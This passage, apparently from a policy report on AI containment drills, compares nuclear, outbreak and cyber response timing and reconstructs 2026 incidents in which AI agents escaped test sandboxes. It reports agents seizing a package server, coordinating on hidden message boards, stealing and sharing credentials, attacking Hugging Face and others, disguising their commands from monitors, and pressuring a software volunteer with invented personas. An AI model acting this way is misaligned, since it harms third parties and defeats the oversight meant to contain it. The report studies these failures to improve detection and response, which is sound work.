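Tabletop exercises are much worse at measuring response time. The organizers announce the alert, so the exercise skips detection. When the duty manager in the hospital-supplier case says, "I'd suspend the account," nobody finds out whether the phone would have woken them, whether their password still works or whether the attacker has a spare key. Organizers may record that the group agreed within five minutes to suspend the account, but this only measures how long the discussion took.

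People also tend to describe the procedure they are supposed to follow. A manager sitting beside the head of security is unlikely to admit they would ignore the first call because the last six alerts were false. To get more honest answers, organizers can interview staff separately beforehand or ask them, before anyone speaks, to write down what they would do.

Scenario writers influence the findings even when they try not to, because they choose what participants know, which options seem available and when the story moves on. The JCDC script lists the desired outcomes of each discussion, which helps a facilitator keep a four-hour session on course. But a group that reaches a listed outcome may only have followed the facilitator's lead.

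Repeating an exercise with new participants, as Smith and colleagues did, helps to separate one group's habits from the effects of the scenario, but it can't remove a bias in the scenario itself. To address that bias, organizers need different writers, ideally including someone who thinks the current plan will fail. They could also change one fact between sessions, for example by making FlowGPT's developer a foreign company, and see whether officials still hesitate to restrict it.

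Despite these weaknesses, tabletops are worth holding because they are cheap and other organizations can reuse a published script. WaterISAC encouraged its members to consider the JCDC's scenario for their own exercises, so a small water utility that couldn't afford to write a scenario can still run one in an afternoon. The utility should adapt the questions to its own plant, since its staff need to discuss who takes manual control of the dosing as well as who informs CISA.

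Tabletops can also involve people who would never join a functional drill, such as ministers. In a crisis like the one RAND described, ministers may have to decide whether to restrict a model that hospitals and banks use. No government will cut off those customers just to practise, so discussion may be the only way to rehearse the decision.

An organization can easily turn some of the results into measurements. If an exercise produces a list of emergency contacts, someone can call every number on a random night and record who answers and how quickly. The list also needs regular checks because people leave their jobs. If a fifth of the contacts leave each year, only 64% of the list is still correct after two years, and CISA and the companies met in Reston more than two years ago.

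## Timed drills in nuclear safety, outbreak response and cyber defence

Tabletop exercises do not time the response, but American nuclear plants have scored their emergency staff against time limits since 2000. Several countries now time their responses to real outbreaks, and the largest European banks must let hired attackers target their live systems. AI companies that want to measure their own responses can copy much from all three, though less than one might expect from the high nuclear scores.

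### Fifteen minutes to decide, fifteen to tell

US nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes.

| Class | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Unusual event | The plant's safety may be slipping, but staff expect no release that needs an outside response |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or could do so; any release should be small |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will; staff don't expect dangerous doses beyond the site boundary |
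| General emergency | The reactor core is melting or about to, and dangerous doses may reach the public |

Each plant writes down in advance the conditions that put it in each emergency class, such as a radiation reading above a stated number. These conditions, called emergency action levels, resemble tripwires, except that a person has to read the instruments and declare the emergency. Setting them in advance also avoids the argument that delayed the ministers in RAND's exercises, who had no agreed threshold for a crisis.

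US federal regulations require nuclear plants to be able to classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of instruments showing that conditions have passed an emergency threshold. Plants must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. They must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately, and no later than an hour after the declaration, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

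State officials should therefore know within half an hour of the first clear reading. OpenAI's two 30-minute targets together give staff an hour to pause an agent, and neither covers a call to anyone outside the company.

The 15-minute nuclear clock starts when the evidence is available to the operators, even if nobody is looking at it, so an operator who overlooks a reading for ten minutes has five minutes left. The AI reporting laws are more lenient, since most of their clocks start only when the company discovers the incident. However, the nuclear clock doesn't count the time before the instruments register a problem, so a plant with a slow sensor could still meet its deadline.

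### How the drill score works

The NRC turns these deadlines into a score called the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator. It covers three kinds of decision: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, and recommending how to protect the public, for example by evacuating a town. The formula is:

score = timely and accurate decisions ÷ opportunities to make one × 100

The score covers both drills and real emergencies from the previous two years. A decision counts as a success only if it is correct and on time.

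One full-scale drill yields eight scored opportunities, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). When the NRC designed the score, it estimated that a one-reactor plant would have about 60 opportunities a year, including short drills during shift training. A two-year score would therefore cover about 120 opportunities.

An AI company could use this method to score the analyst's triage, the manager's decision, the engineer's cutoff and the call to the victim in a single drill. These four results would provide less information than four separate drills, because an analyst who misreads the alert usually spoils the later steps.

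A plant that scores 90% or more on its drills corrects its own mistakes under routine inspection. Below 90%, the NRC increases its oversight, and below 70% it gets involved in the corrections. No score triggers a shutdown, because the NRC found no risk calculation that links a particular drill score to a reactor being unsafe to run.

The 90% mark is less scientific than it looks. NRC staff reviewed reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and counted 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They had to assume that inspectors had recorded every significant failure, so an exercise with no recorded problems counted as a complete success. They then subtracted what they called a standard deviation, 9.7 percentage points, and rounded the result up to 90%.

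The NRC concedes that this may not be a rigorous use of the standard deviation. It isn't, because the staff simply took the square root of the success rate. For 120 independent decisions with a 96.4% success rate, the standard deviation is:

√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

Subtracting that would have put the mark near 95%. At 90%, a plant with the average success rate has less than a one in 2,000 chance of failing through bad luck, though the chance is higher if failures cluster in one bad drill. The mark therefore identifies plants that are much worse than average but not those that are only somewhat worse. A panel of federal, state and industry experts endorsed the 90% mark as a high but workable standard, which is a better reason for using it than the arithmetic.

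The NRC also worried that a plant could meet the target by using the same small team every year and coaching it through numerous "dress rehearsals". So it added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill or a real event in the past two years. The NRC increases oversight if the share drops below 80%. A drill counts towards this share only if its results also count towards the performance score, so a plant can't get credit for putting weaker staff through unscored drills.

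Plants can raise a poor score by holding more drills. Suppose a plant gets 107 decisions right out of 120, or 89.2%. Two more full-scale drills without a mistake would make it 123 out of 136, or 90.4%. The NRC considered limiting how many decisions could count but decided against it, because it wants plants to practise more when their staff are getting worse at these decisions. Officially evaluated exercises and real emergencies always count. The plant chooses which other drills to include, but can't remove one because it went badly.

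### Who watches, and what follows a bad drill

NRC inspectors assess one exercise at each plant every two years. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in July, gives them 80 to 85 hours for this. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026) also requires them to check beforehand whether the plant's scenario lets staff demonstrate key skills, which takes another 10 to 12 hours. FEMA evaluates the state and local authorities, whose decisions determine whether the plant's warning is effective.

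The inspectors also judge whether the plant can find its own mistakes. After an exercise, the plant writes a critique of its performance, and the inspectors compare it with what they saw. Under NRC inspection guidance from 2002, a poor drill is "not a regulatory issue" if the plant has corrected the problem or entered it in its system for corrections. The NRC's current rules for grading inspection findings, set out in May 2026, have separate procedures for an inadequate critique and for a weakness the plant failed to correct.

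This gives plants a reason to be honest, because admitting a bad drill does them little harm and overlooking one can do more. AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive, because missing a published target in a drill may count against them under California's SB 53.

### Ten years without a failing score

No plant's drill score appears to have fallen below 90% between 2015 and 2024. Every indicator that left the top band in those years involved a plant transient, a sudden change in how the reactor was running, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC reported that in the assessments for 2025, five reactors needed extra inspection because of one or two items of low safety significance, and none was in a worse category.

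Ten years without a failure don't show that anyone has improved, because a plant performing at the 1990s average would almost never have failed either. The staff may be very good, but the record mostly shows that the score no longer separates good plants from middling ones. An AI company that copied the 90% mark could end up with equally uninformative passes.

The NRC took the record as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 its commissioners approved a package that cuts direct inspection hours by about 38%. Inspectors will evaluate drills every two years instead of every year. NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026) sets the same two-year schedule for checking the emergency indicators themselves. The NRC has told its staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028.

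Cutting inspections that rarely find problems is reasonable unless the inspections helped keep problems rare. The plants supply the scores, and outsiders will now check them less often. Drills may also become more important. In July the NRC (2026) proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, in which plants have fewer fixed planning rules to follow and demonstrate in drills that they can respond.

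Most of these drills rehearse accidents. The nuclear exercise closest to deliberate misuse is force-on-force, in which mock attackers try to get past the guards and reach equipment that a saboteur could use to cause a release. Federal law requires one at least every three years. On 3 April 2026, the NRC voted for a new security programme that uses about half the inspection resources of the old one. The change also affects these exercises.

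The NRC currently picks the targets, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and a plant may write the scenario around them. After the current three-year cycle, the plant will conduct the exercise and the NRC will observe it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency also plans to move away from supplying the mock attackers and their equipment, and its staff have until June 2028 to explain how this will work. They will have to address the incentive for a plant that chooses its own attackers to choose weak ones.

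The NRC publishes each plant's emergency drill score but keeps its security indicator secret to avoid helping an adversary. AI companies could likewise publish their response times but not which attacks the monitor missed.

### Real outbreaks against the clock

The best-known response-time target in public health is 7-1-7. Under this target, health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detecting it. The authorities should then complete seven early response actions within 7 days of being notified. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia, dates the proposal to July 2021.

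The people who promote 7-1-7 wanted numbers that politicians would remember. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) explain that the target simplifies existing measures of timeliness for communication and advocacy, and cite the 90-90-90 HIV targets as an example of how clear goals can hold people to account. The same time limits apply to botulism, measles and Lassa fever, which spread in very different ways, so the limits can't have been derived from the harm each disease does. A fast-moving outbreak could be out of control by day 15 even if everyone met the target.

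The outbreak clock starts much earlier than the nuclear one. For a disease that isn't normally present in the country, it starts when the first patient, or the first linked to the outbreak, develops symptoms. The event counts as detected on the date anyone first records it in any system. The target therefore includes the time before anyone knew there was a problem.

| Share of events that met each part | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
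| --- | --- | --- |
| Events assessed | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response completed within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The five countries were Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The Thai figures come from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. The five countries hand-picked serious events that represented the risks they face and had usable records, while Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria for a health threat, so the two columns don't show progress over time.

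Thailand did fairly well at every stage but still missed the full target half the time. If the stages were independent, it would meet all three targets about 52% of the time (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83), which is close to the actual result. Separate success rates for each stage can therefore make the whole response look more reliable than it is, as separate percentiles can.

Starting a response was also much easier than completing it. In the five countries, officials took at least one of the seven actions within a day in 80% of events, but completed all the applicable ones within a week in only 49%. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, protecting health facilities and informing the public. In the hospital-supplier case, freezing the account would be the quick first action, and finding the attacker's spare key would be one of the slower ones.

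Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had slowed them down. Of the 41 obstacles to detection, 25 arose in communities or health facilities, and the most common was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Delays in notification and response arose most often in district or state offices. These findings are more useful than a score because they help a ministry decide whether to train nurses or give district offices an emergency fund.

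Thai officials responded on time to 99% of dangerous communicable disease events but detected only 71% of them on time. AI companies may likewise miss detection targets more often than response targets.

A disease may keep spreading for months after 7-1-7 is met, because the last 7 stands for getting a full response under way, not for containing the outbreak. The target's advantage over a drill is that it is measured on real outbreaks, which nobody can rehearse for. An AI developer could use its own confirmed cases of misuse in the same way, by working out from its logs when each one began and what caused the delay.

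### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

American laboratories that hold select agents, the legal term for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, must run a drill or exercise at least once a year to test their plans for security, biosafety and incident response. Afterwards they must revise the plans if necessary and record how the drill tested them, what went wrong, what staff did about it and who took part.

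The duty is weak because the rules set no time limit or pass mark for the drill. A laboratory could take hours to notice a missing vial and still comply, as long as it recorded the problem and fixed the plan. One drill a year is also too few to support a claim about response times, which would need many successes. The written record is the part most worth copying, because an inspector can use it to check whether last year's problem has recurred.

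### Attacks that nobody announced

Cyber defence has the harshest drills. In a red-team exercise, hired or government attackers break into an organization while its defenders go about their normal work.

CISA ran a simulated attack on a federal agency in 2023 and published an account in July 2024. Its team got in through a web server that had not been patched for a known flaw, and later used phishing emails to reach another part of the network. The agency did not notice the intrusion for about five months. CISA's team told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after exploiting it, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch.

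The time to detect was five months, compared with six hours in the hospital-supplier case. This is only one agency, and CISA may choose to publish the most instructive cases. The attackers were also skilled, and they were imitating a foreign government and trying hard to avoid detection. Still, no tabletop exercise would have produced this result, because tabletops skip detection.

The European Union has made such tests a legal duty for part of its financial sector. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial authorities select the banks and other firms that must undergo what the law calls threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. The test works roughly like this:

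1. The firm appoints a small control team, which keeps the test secret from the defenders, and agrees the scope with the authority.
2. Specialists study which real groups might attack the firm and how.
3. The testers use those methods against live systems that support the firm's critical functions, for at least 12 weeks.
4. When the attack is over, the testers and defenders go through it together and establish what the defenders saw, what they missed and why.
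5. The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the authority confirms that the test met the rules.

The twelve weeks matter because they let the attackers work slowly, and an AI developer can't rehearse a slow campaign in an afternoon. In a comparable test, outsiders would open ordinary customer accounts and use the developer's model to attack a dummy company for three months, while the developer's analysts worked as usual.

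A European test has no pass mark. If a bank could fail, it would have a strong reason to hire less aggressive attackers and keep its weakest systems out of scope. But without a mark, outsiders can't tell from the authority's confirmation whether the defenders detected the attack on the second day or not at all.

### What the five systems share

| System | When the clock starts | Who observes | Pass mark | What must follow |
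| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear drill score | Instruments show that conditions have passed an emergency level | NRC inspectors | 90% timely and accurate | The plant corrects its weaknesses |
| 7-1-7 | The outbreak emerges | Officials review their own events | 7 days, 1 day and 7 days | Nothing compulsory, though results can feed national plans |
| Pathogen laboratories | No set point | Federal inspectors can check the records | None | The laboratory revises its plan and records what it did |
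| CISA red team | The attackers get in | CISA, which also attacks | None | CISA makes recommendations |
| European bank tests | The testers begin the attack | The financial authority | None | The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses |

A complete design would have a defined start to the clock, an outside observer, a pass mark and a required correction. Only the nuclear score has all four. Regulators require correction most often and a pass mark least often. They are right to insist on correction, because a drill that changes nothing has only measured the problem. A pass mark works best where someone other than the organization under test controls how hard the test is. The NRC is about to loosen that control for mock attacks, and the Europeans avoid the issue by not setting a pass mark.

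OpenAI's August plan has a defined start and a time limit, but it names no outside observer for a drill.

### Whether the comparison with AI holds

A reactor that loses coolant behaves in ways nuclear engineers understand and that don't change from year to year, so they can set an emergency level, test it and keep it for decades. AI models change much faster, and there is no agreed list of readings that come before an AI disaster. A nuclear operator also has good reason to believe an instrument when its reading passes an emergency level, but in the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, fewer than one alert in a hundred was real.

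Rehearsal may also explain much of the nuclear plants' high scores. The plants write most of their scenarios, and their crews practise similar ones for years. Nuclear staff succeeded in 96% of exercise decisions in the 1990s. Performance looks much worse where nobody could prepare for the event. Countries met the full 7-1-7 target in 27% to 50% of outbreaks, and a federal agency missed an intruder for five months. This gap is consistent with rehearsal raising the scores, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect because the tasks and organizations differ.

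The best reply is that part of the response depends little on the hazard. A sleeping manager takes as long to answer a call about a runaway agent as one about a broken pump. A company can measure that delay today, even if it understands little about its next model.

This reply is sound, but it covers a small part of the problem. In the hospital-supplier case, nuclear-style timing applies well only to the decision and the cutoff, which took 15 of the 390 minutes. Triage depends heavily on understanding what the model was doing, and detection depends on the monitor.

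For the rest, cyber defence is the better model because, as with AI, attackers change their methods and the systems they target change every year. Under the European rules, specialists study current attackers before each test to account for this. Companies can still hold drills for new hazards, but they can't conclude much from a score that rose from one year to the next if both the attack and the model changed.

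AI containment drills shouldn't reuse these time limits. A fifteen-minute limit suits a reactor accident, which usually takes hours to endanger the public. It would be far too long for an intruder who starts copying data within four minutes, and needlessly short for a novice who is weeks away from a biological weapon.

An AI company could measure how much advance notice shortens its response times in drills. It could run the same scenario with two comparable on-call teams, telling only one of them the date, and then swap their roles for a different scenario. If teams take 12 minutes with notice and 50 minutes without it, the company should plan for a 50-minute response.

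## What real incidents show about detection and containment times

A real incident reaches the on-call team without notice, so it tests the whole response, including detection. Five cases have enough dates to time at least part of the response. All clock times are in UTC.

| Incident | Kind | Onset | First alert | Containment | Notice to those affected | Total exposure time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
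| OpenAI agents take over an internal server, 2026 | Unauthorized agent action | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July | Software's maker, 6 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and attack outside systems, 2026 | Unauthorized agent action | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July, 00:55 at the earliest | Hugging Face, 20 July | At least 12 days |
| The same attack, timed at Hugging Face | Unauthorized agent action | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July, about 14:14 | Public notice, 16 July | About 58 hours |
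| Agents in a UK government test target real people, 2026 | Unauthorized agent action | 25 July | 28 July, morning | Within an hour of the alert | GitHub, before publication in August | About 2 to 3½ days |
| Spies use Claude Code to break into organizations, 2025 | Misuse | Not stated | Mid-September | Over the next ten days | During the same ten days | Unknown |

### Three warnings before the breach

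OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments where many of them could get software only through an internal package server. The agents learned to leave notes for one another on the server, then found ways to make it fetch material from the internet.

According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped the agents then.

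On the evening of 26 June, agents taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day because agents were scanning the research network. On-call staff correctly traced the alert to the evaluation, then advised that the run need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly focuses on that decision.

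The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, less than 28 hours after the takeover, and staff found the cause. Detection therefore worked, but escalation failed because nobody who saw the alert treated it as a reason to stop. The agents kept control of the server for another eight days, until their own activity overloaded it late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found the unauthorized administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

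Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that there was a message board or why it mattered. The June responders had already identified it, but the information apparently never reached them. A drill could test for this by having one shift close an alert and checking a week later whether another shift finds the first one's notes.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The message board and the internet route were both open when OpenAI trained the model that led the attack, and ending one evaluation would not have changed what the model had learned. Stopping the run would have helped only if OpenAI had also asked why agents were cooperating and paused similar evaluations until it had an answer.

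OpenAI instead rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness in the same server. That afternoon they set up a new message board by a different method.

OpenAI had contained the June incident in the strict sense that the agents couldn't resume by the same route. But closing one route does little to contain hundreds of agents that are searching for another. Before restarting agents like these, a developer should test whether they still try to get out. OpenAI could have done this by watching a small batch for a day before launching the rest.

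### Eleven days without an alert

Detection failed between 8 July and 19 July. Agents reached the internet, broke into a customer's workload at the cloud company Modal, attacked Hugging Face for more than two days and then stopped. During that time, OpenAI's monitors did not lead anyone to the attack.

The alert on 19 July fired because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach, so this alert didn't concern Hugging Face either. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn about the breach.

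The time to detect depends heavily on which event starts the clock.

| Start of the clock | Time until the alert at 12:03 on 19 July |
| --- | --- |
| An agent first leaves a file on the package server, 20 April | 90 days |
| Agents first reach the internet through the server, 26 May | Almost 54 days |
| Agents regain internet access after the repair, 8 July | 11½ days |
| Hugging Face's systems first disclose secrets to an agent, 11 July | 8 days 7 hours |

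Leaving a file on a server harms nobody, so 90 days overstates the delay. The May date is a stronger starting point, because that evening agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public to create and change material on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach, so it's best treated as an earlier incident that nobody stopped. The delay for the July attack should be measured from 8 July, when the agents left the area they were allowed to use.

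Investigators also disagree about individual times. OpenAI's event table lists the first code execution in the Modal customer's workload at 08:30 on 9 July. Hugging Face recovered logs from that workload and found commands running there with full control from 04:01, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. A difference of four and a half hours hardly changes a total of 12 days, but nobody could tell from these times whether a team had met a 30-minute target.

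### From the alert to the stop

OpenAI's event table is precise about 19 July, so it's possible to see what the agents did while the humans were responding.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03 | The monitor raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
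| 17:34 | An agent solves the hacking challenge it had been set | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The secrets included passwords and keys for other systems, as well as credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Each hour of delay added to the work of containment because staff had to replace every secret the agents had read. The delay could also have made the next alert less trustworthy.

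OpenAI doesn't say when someone first opened the alert, or how much of the five and a half hours went to triage, the decision and the action. The breakdown matters because an unanswered call would need a different remedy from a long argument about whether to stop.

The day of the week may have affected response times. 19 July was a Sunday, and the alert came at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face started on a Saturday. Four events are too few to show that weekends cause delay, and OpenAI may have had staff on duty elsewhere. But a company that holds its drills only on weekday afternoons wouldn't have rehearsed a weekend response.

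In the early hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of programs the agents had created, disabled 311 areas of the server used for the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the evaluation from running anywhere. These steps make 20 July the earliest reasonable date for containment. Only one containment step that day has an exact time, 00:55.

Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. A drill that ends when the visible runs stop would miss a version like that.

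### Whether 30 minutes would have been fast enough

OpenAI's August plan gives staff 30 minutes to receive a notification and another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. If staff had met these targets on 19 July, they would have paused the activity by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

The targets look weaker when compared with the events of 11 July. An agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38, and within 26 minutes, by 05:04, live credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. Even if a monitor had fired at exactly 04:38, OpenAI could have paused at 05:38 and still met both targets, though the credentials had been on the board for 34 minutes by then.

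No agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07, so a pause at 05:38 would still have come ten and a half hours earlier. The pause would have had to cover every agent that could read the message board, because agents in separate evaluations were picking up the shared credentials. If staff had paused only the run that set off the alert, other agents could have carried on with what it had found.

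To stop the sharing itself, detection and response together had to take less than 26 minutes. Allowing five minutes for detection and applying the factor-of-2 margin used earlier, the response would have to take no more than about ten minutes in drills. An automatic freeze could realistically meet that target, but it would be very hard for a person woken at night.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary by Hugging Face's investigators, who recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 July to 13 July. According to noze, there were 7,677 on 11 July alone. That averages more than five a minute, so about 320 actions would take place in the hour allowed by OpenAI's two targets.

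The number of agents also grew quickly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and around 1,200 eventually took part. A responder who needed two minutes to stop each agent would have taken under two hours to stop the first 50, but 40 hours to stop 1,200.

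The attack also slowed because many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. This was unrelated to any alert, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why it happened. If the runs had continued for another day, the attack might have done more damage with the same total exposure.

### OpenAI's claim about its new monitors

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitors it had deployed by August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If this is right, the monitors fix the most important weakness from July. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and about finding one another.

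But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood. It says hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour in old records. A monitor that detects the July attack might miss one that looks different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the test.

"More than a day before" is also imprecise. Agents reached the internet about 76 hours before the breach began, so a page sent 25 hours before the breach would have come 51 hours after they got out. By then they had broken into the Modal customer's workload and used a stranger's credentials on another service. The page might have come much earlier, but OpenAI's claim implies only that it would have come in time to protect Hugging Face.

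The people paged also have to stop the activity, which did not happen after the alert of 27 June. Replaying old records through a monitor doesn't test whether people would follow the new pause rule. OpenAI could test both the monitor and the staff response by replaying the early July activity during an ordinary week, without warning the people on call.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some of this, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements may be true, but a monitor that checks what agents report doing needs a second source, such as the network's own records.

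Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the claim or the times for 19 and 20 July. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The times for 19 and 20 July come from OpenAI, and it is unclear how much its hired advisers checked.

### How Hugging Face found the attack

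Hugging Face's first effective alert probably came on Monday 13 July, about two days after the breach began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't give a time for the first alert, but the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recorded action, on the Monday, came after its security team had cut network access.

noze reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security had produced signals earlier, but nobody had connected them and the system hadn't raised their severity as it should have. This falls between failed detection and failed escalation, because each tripwire worked but an analyst looking at any one signal would have seen a minor event. Hugging Face eventually found the attack with a language model that compares signals and looks for a pattern.

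The agents took about 18 hours, from 04:38 to 22:43 on the Saturday, to go from the first disclosure of secrets to administrator control of several groups of machines. If Hugging Face had needed three hours to respond, and had doubled that for safety, an alert within the first 12 hours would have been soon enough. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

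To contain the attack, responders had to replace every credential the agents had stolen. The agents had disguised their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of those credentials. Responders who stopped there could easily have believed they were finished while the remaining stolen credentials still worked.

For the fuller search, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack records it submitted because an investigator's request looked too much like an attacker's. It then switched to an openly downloadable model on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. A drill can test for this problem with little preparation by giving the analysis tool some old attack logs and checking whether it refuses them.

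Hugging Face's experience is also better evidence about misuse than OpenAI's. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model was attacking it or who was running the model, and it reported the attack to the police as it would have reported any intruder. A criminal directing the same agents would have produced much the same signals on the company's network. OpenAI was looking for a fault in its own tests and could stop every run it found.

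### Who told whom, and when

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct how OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. OpenAI learned that it was the source when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because someone had used them in the attack.

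Hugging Face therefore heard from OpenAI, the source of the attack, nine days after the first secrets leaked and a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own. OpenAI was quick if the time is measured from discovery, as it would be under most reporting laws. Its monitor raised an alert on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

Two or three of the nine days may have been avoidable. A company that tests hacking agents should check its own agents as soon as it reads that an unknown hacking agent has attacked somebody. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's package server, though the date of that finding is unclear. A conversation on 17 July about possible sources might have revealed the connection before agents read the 956 secrets on the 19th.

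Other victims waited longer to be told. OpenAI (2026) first named only Hugging Face in its public notice, then added a week later that agents had used four accounts on four other services. It was still contacting service owners on 28 July, 19 days after agents began using one of the accounts to store and pass on stolen material. The owners of smaller accounts were the least likely to notice the intrusion themselves, so an early warning, even an uncertain one, would have helped them more than it would have helped Hugging Face.

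In a notification drill, the organizers could give staff a news report of an attack on another company and a few suspicious log entries, then time how long it takes someone to call the victim and say, "This might be us."

### The UK institute's one-hour response

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions that agents took against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a software volunteer into accepting malicious code.

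The activity started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July a monitor detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

That hour is the fastest containment time in the table, but nobody noticed anything for at least two days before the alert. The response after the alert took at most about 2% of the total exposure time, compared with 8% in the hospital-supplier case.

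The alert was also partly luck. It came from a general monitor for AISI's network rather than one built to watch the evaluation, and it fired because the agent had used Tor to bypass some of GitHub's restrictions. The same deception over an ordinary connection might have continued until somebody complained. The human maintainer, not the alert, protected the project by refusing the code.

AISI's one hour and OpenAI's five and a half hours are not a fair comparison, because AISI had 122 runs to deal with and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's alert also came on a Tuesday morning, and its staff quickly found an attack on a real software project, which left no doubt about whether to stop.

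Ending the runs didn't remove what one agent had left online, which included public offers to cooperate and accounts and files that others could reuse. Later agents found and used this material, and the route wasn't fully closed until AISI and GitHub had removed it. AISI notified GitHub and worked with it on the clean-up before publishing its account in August, so full containment took longer than the hour AISI reports.

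### Other incidents up to November 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected test models to the internet. Hindustan Times summarizes what happened in each, but without clock times:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organization's system and read a user's personal information, after its own attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
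- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

The first case is unusual because the agent apparently tried to stop and couldn't. Most shutdown drills test whether an agent obeys an outside order to stop. This case suggests also testing whether an agent that decides to stop can end its run and call a person.

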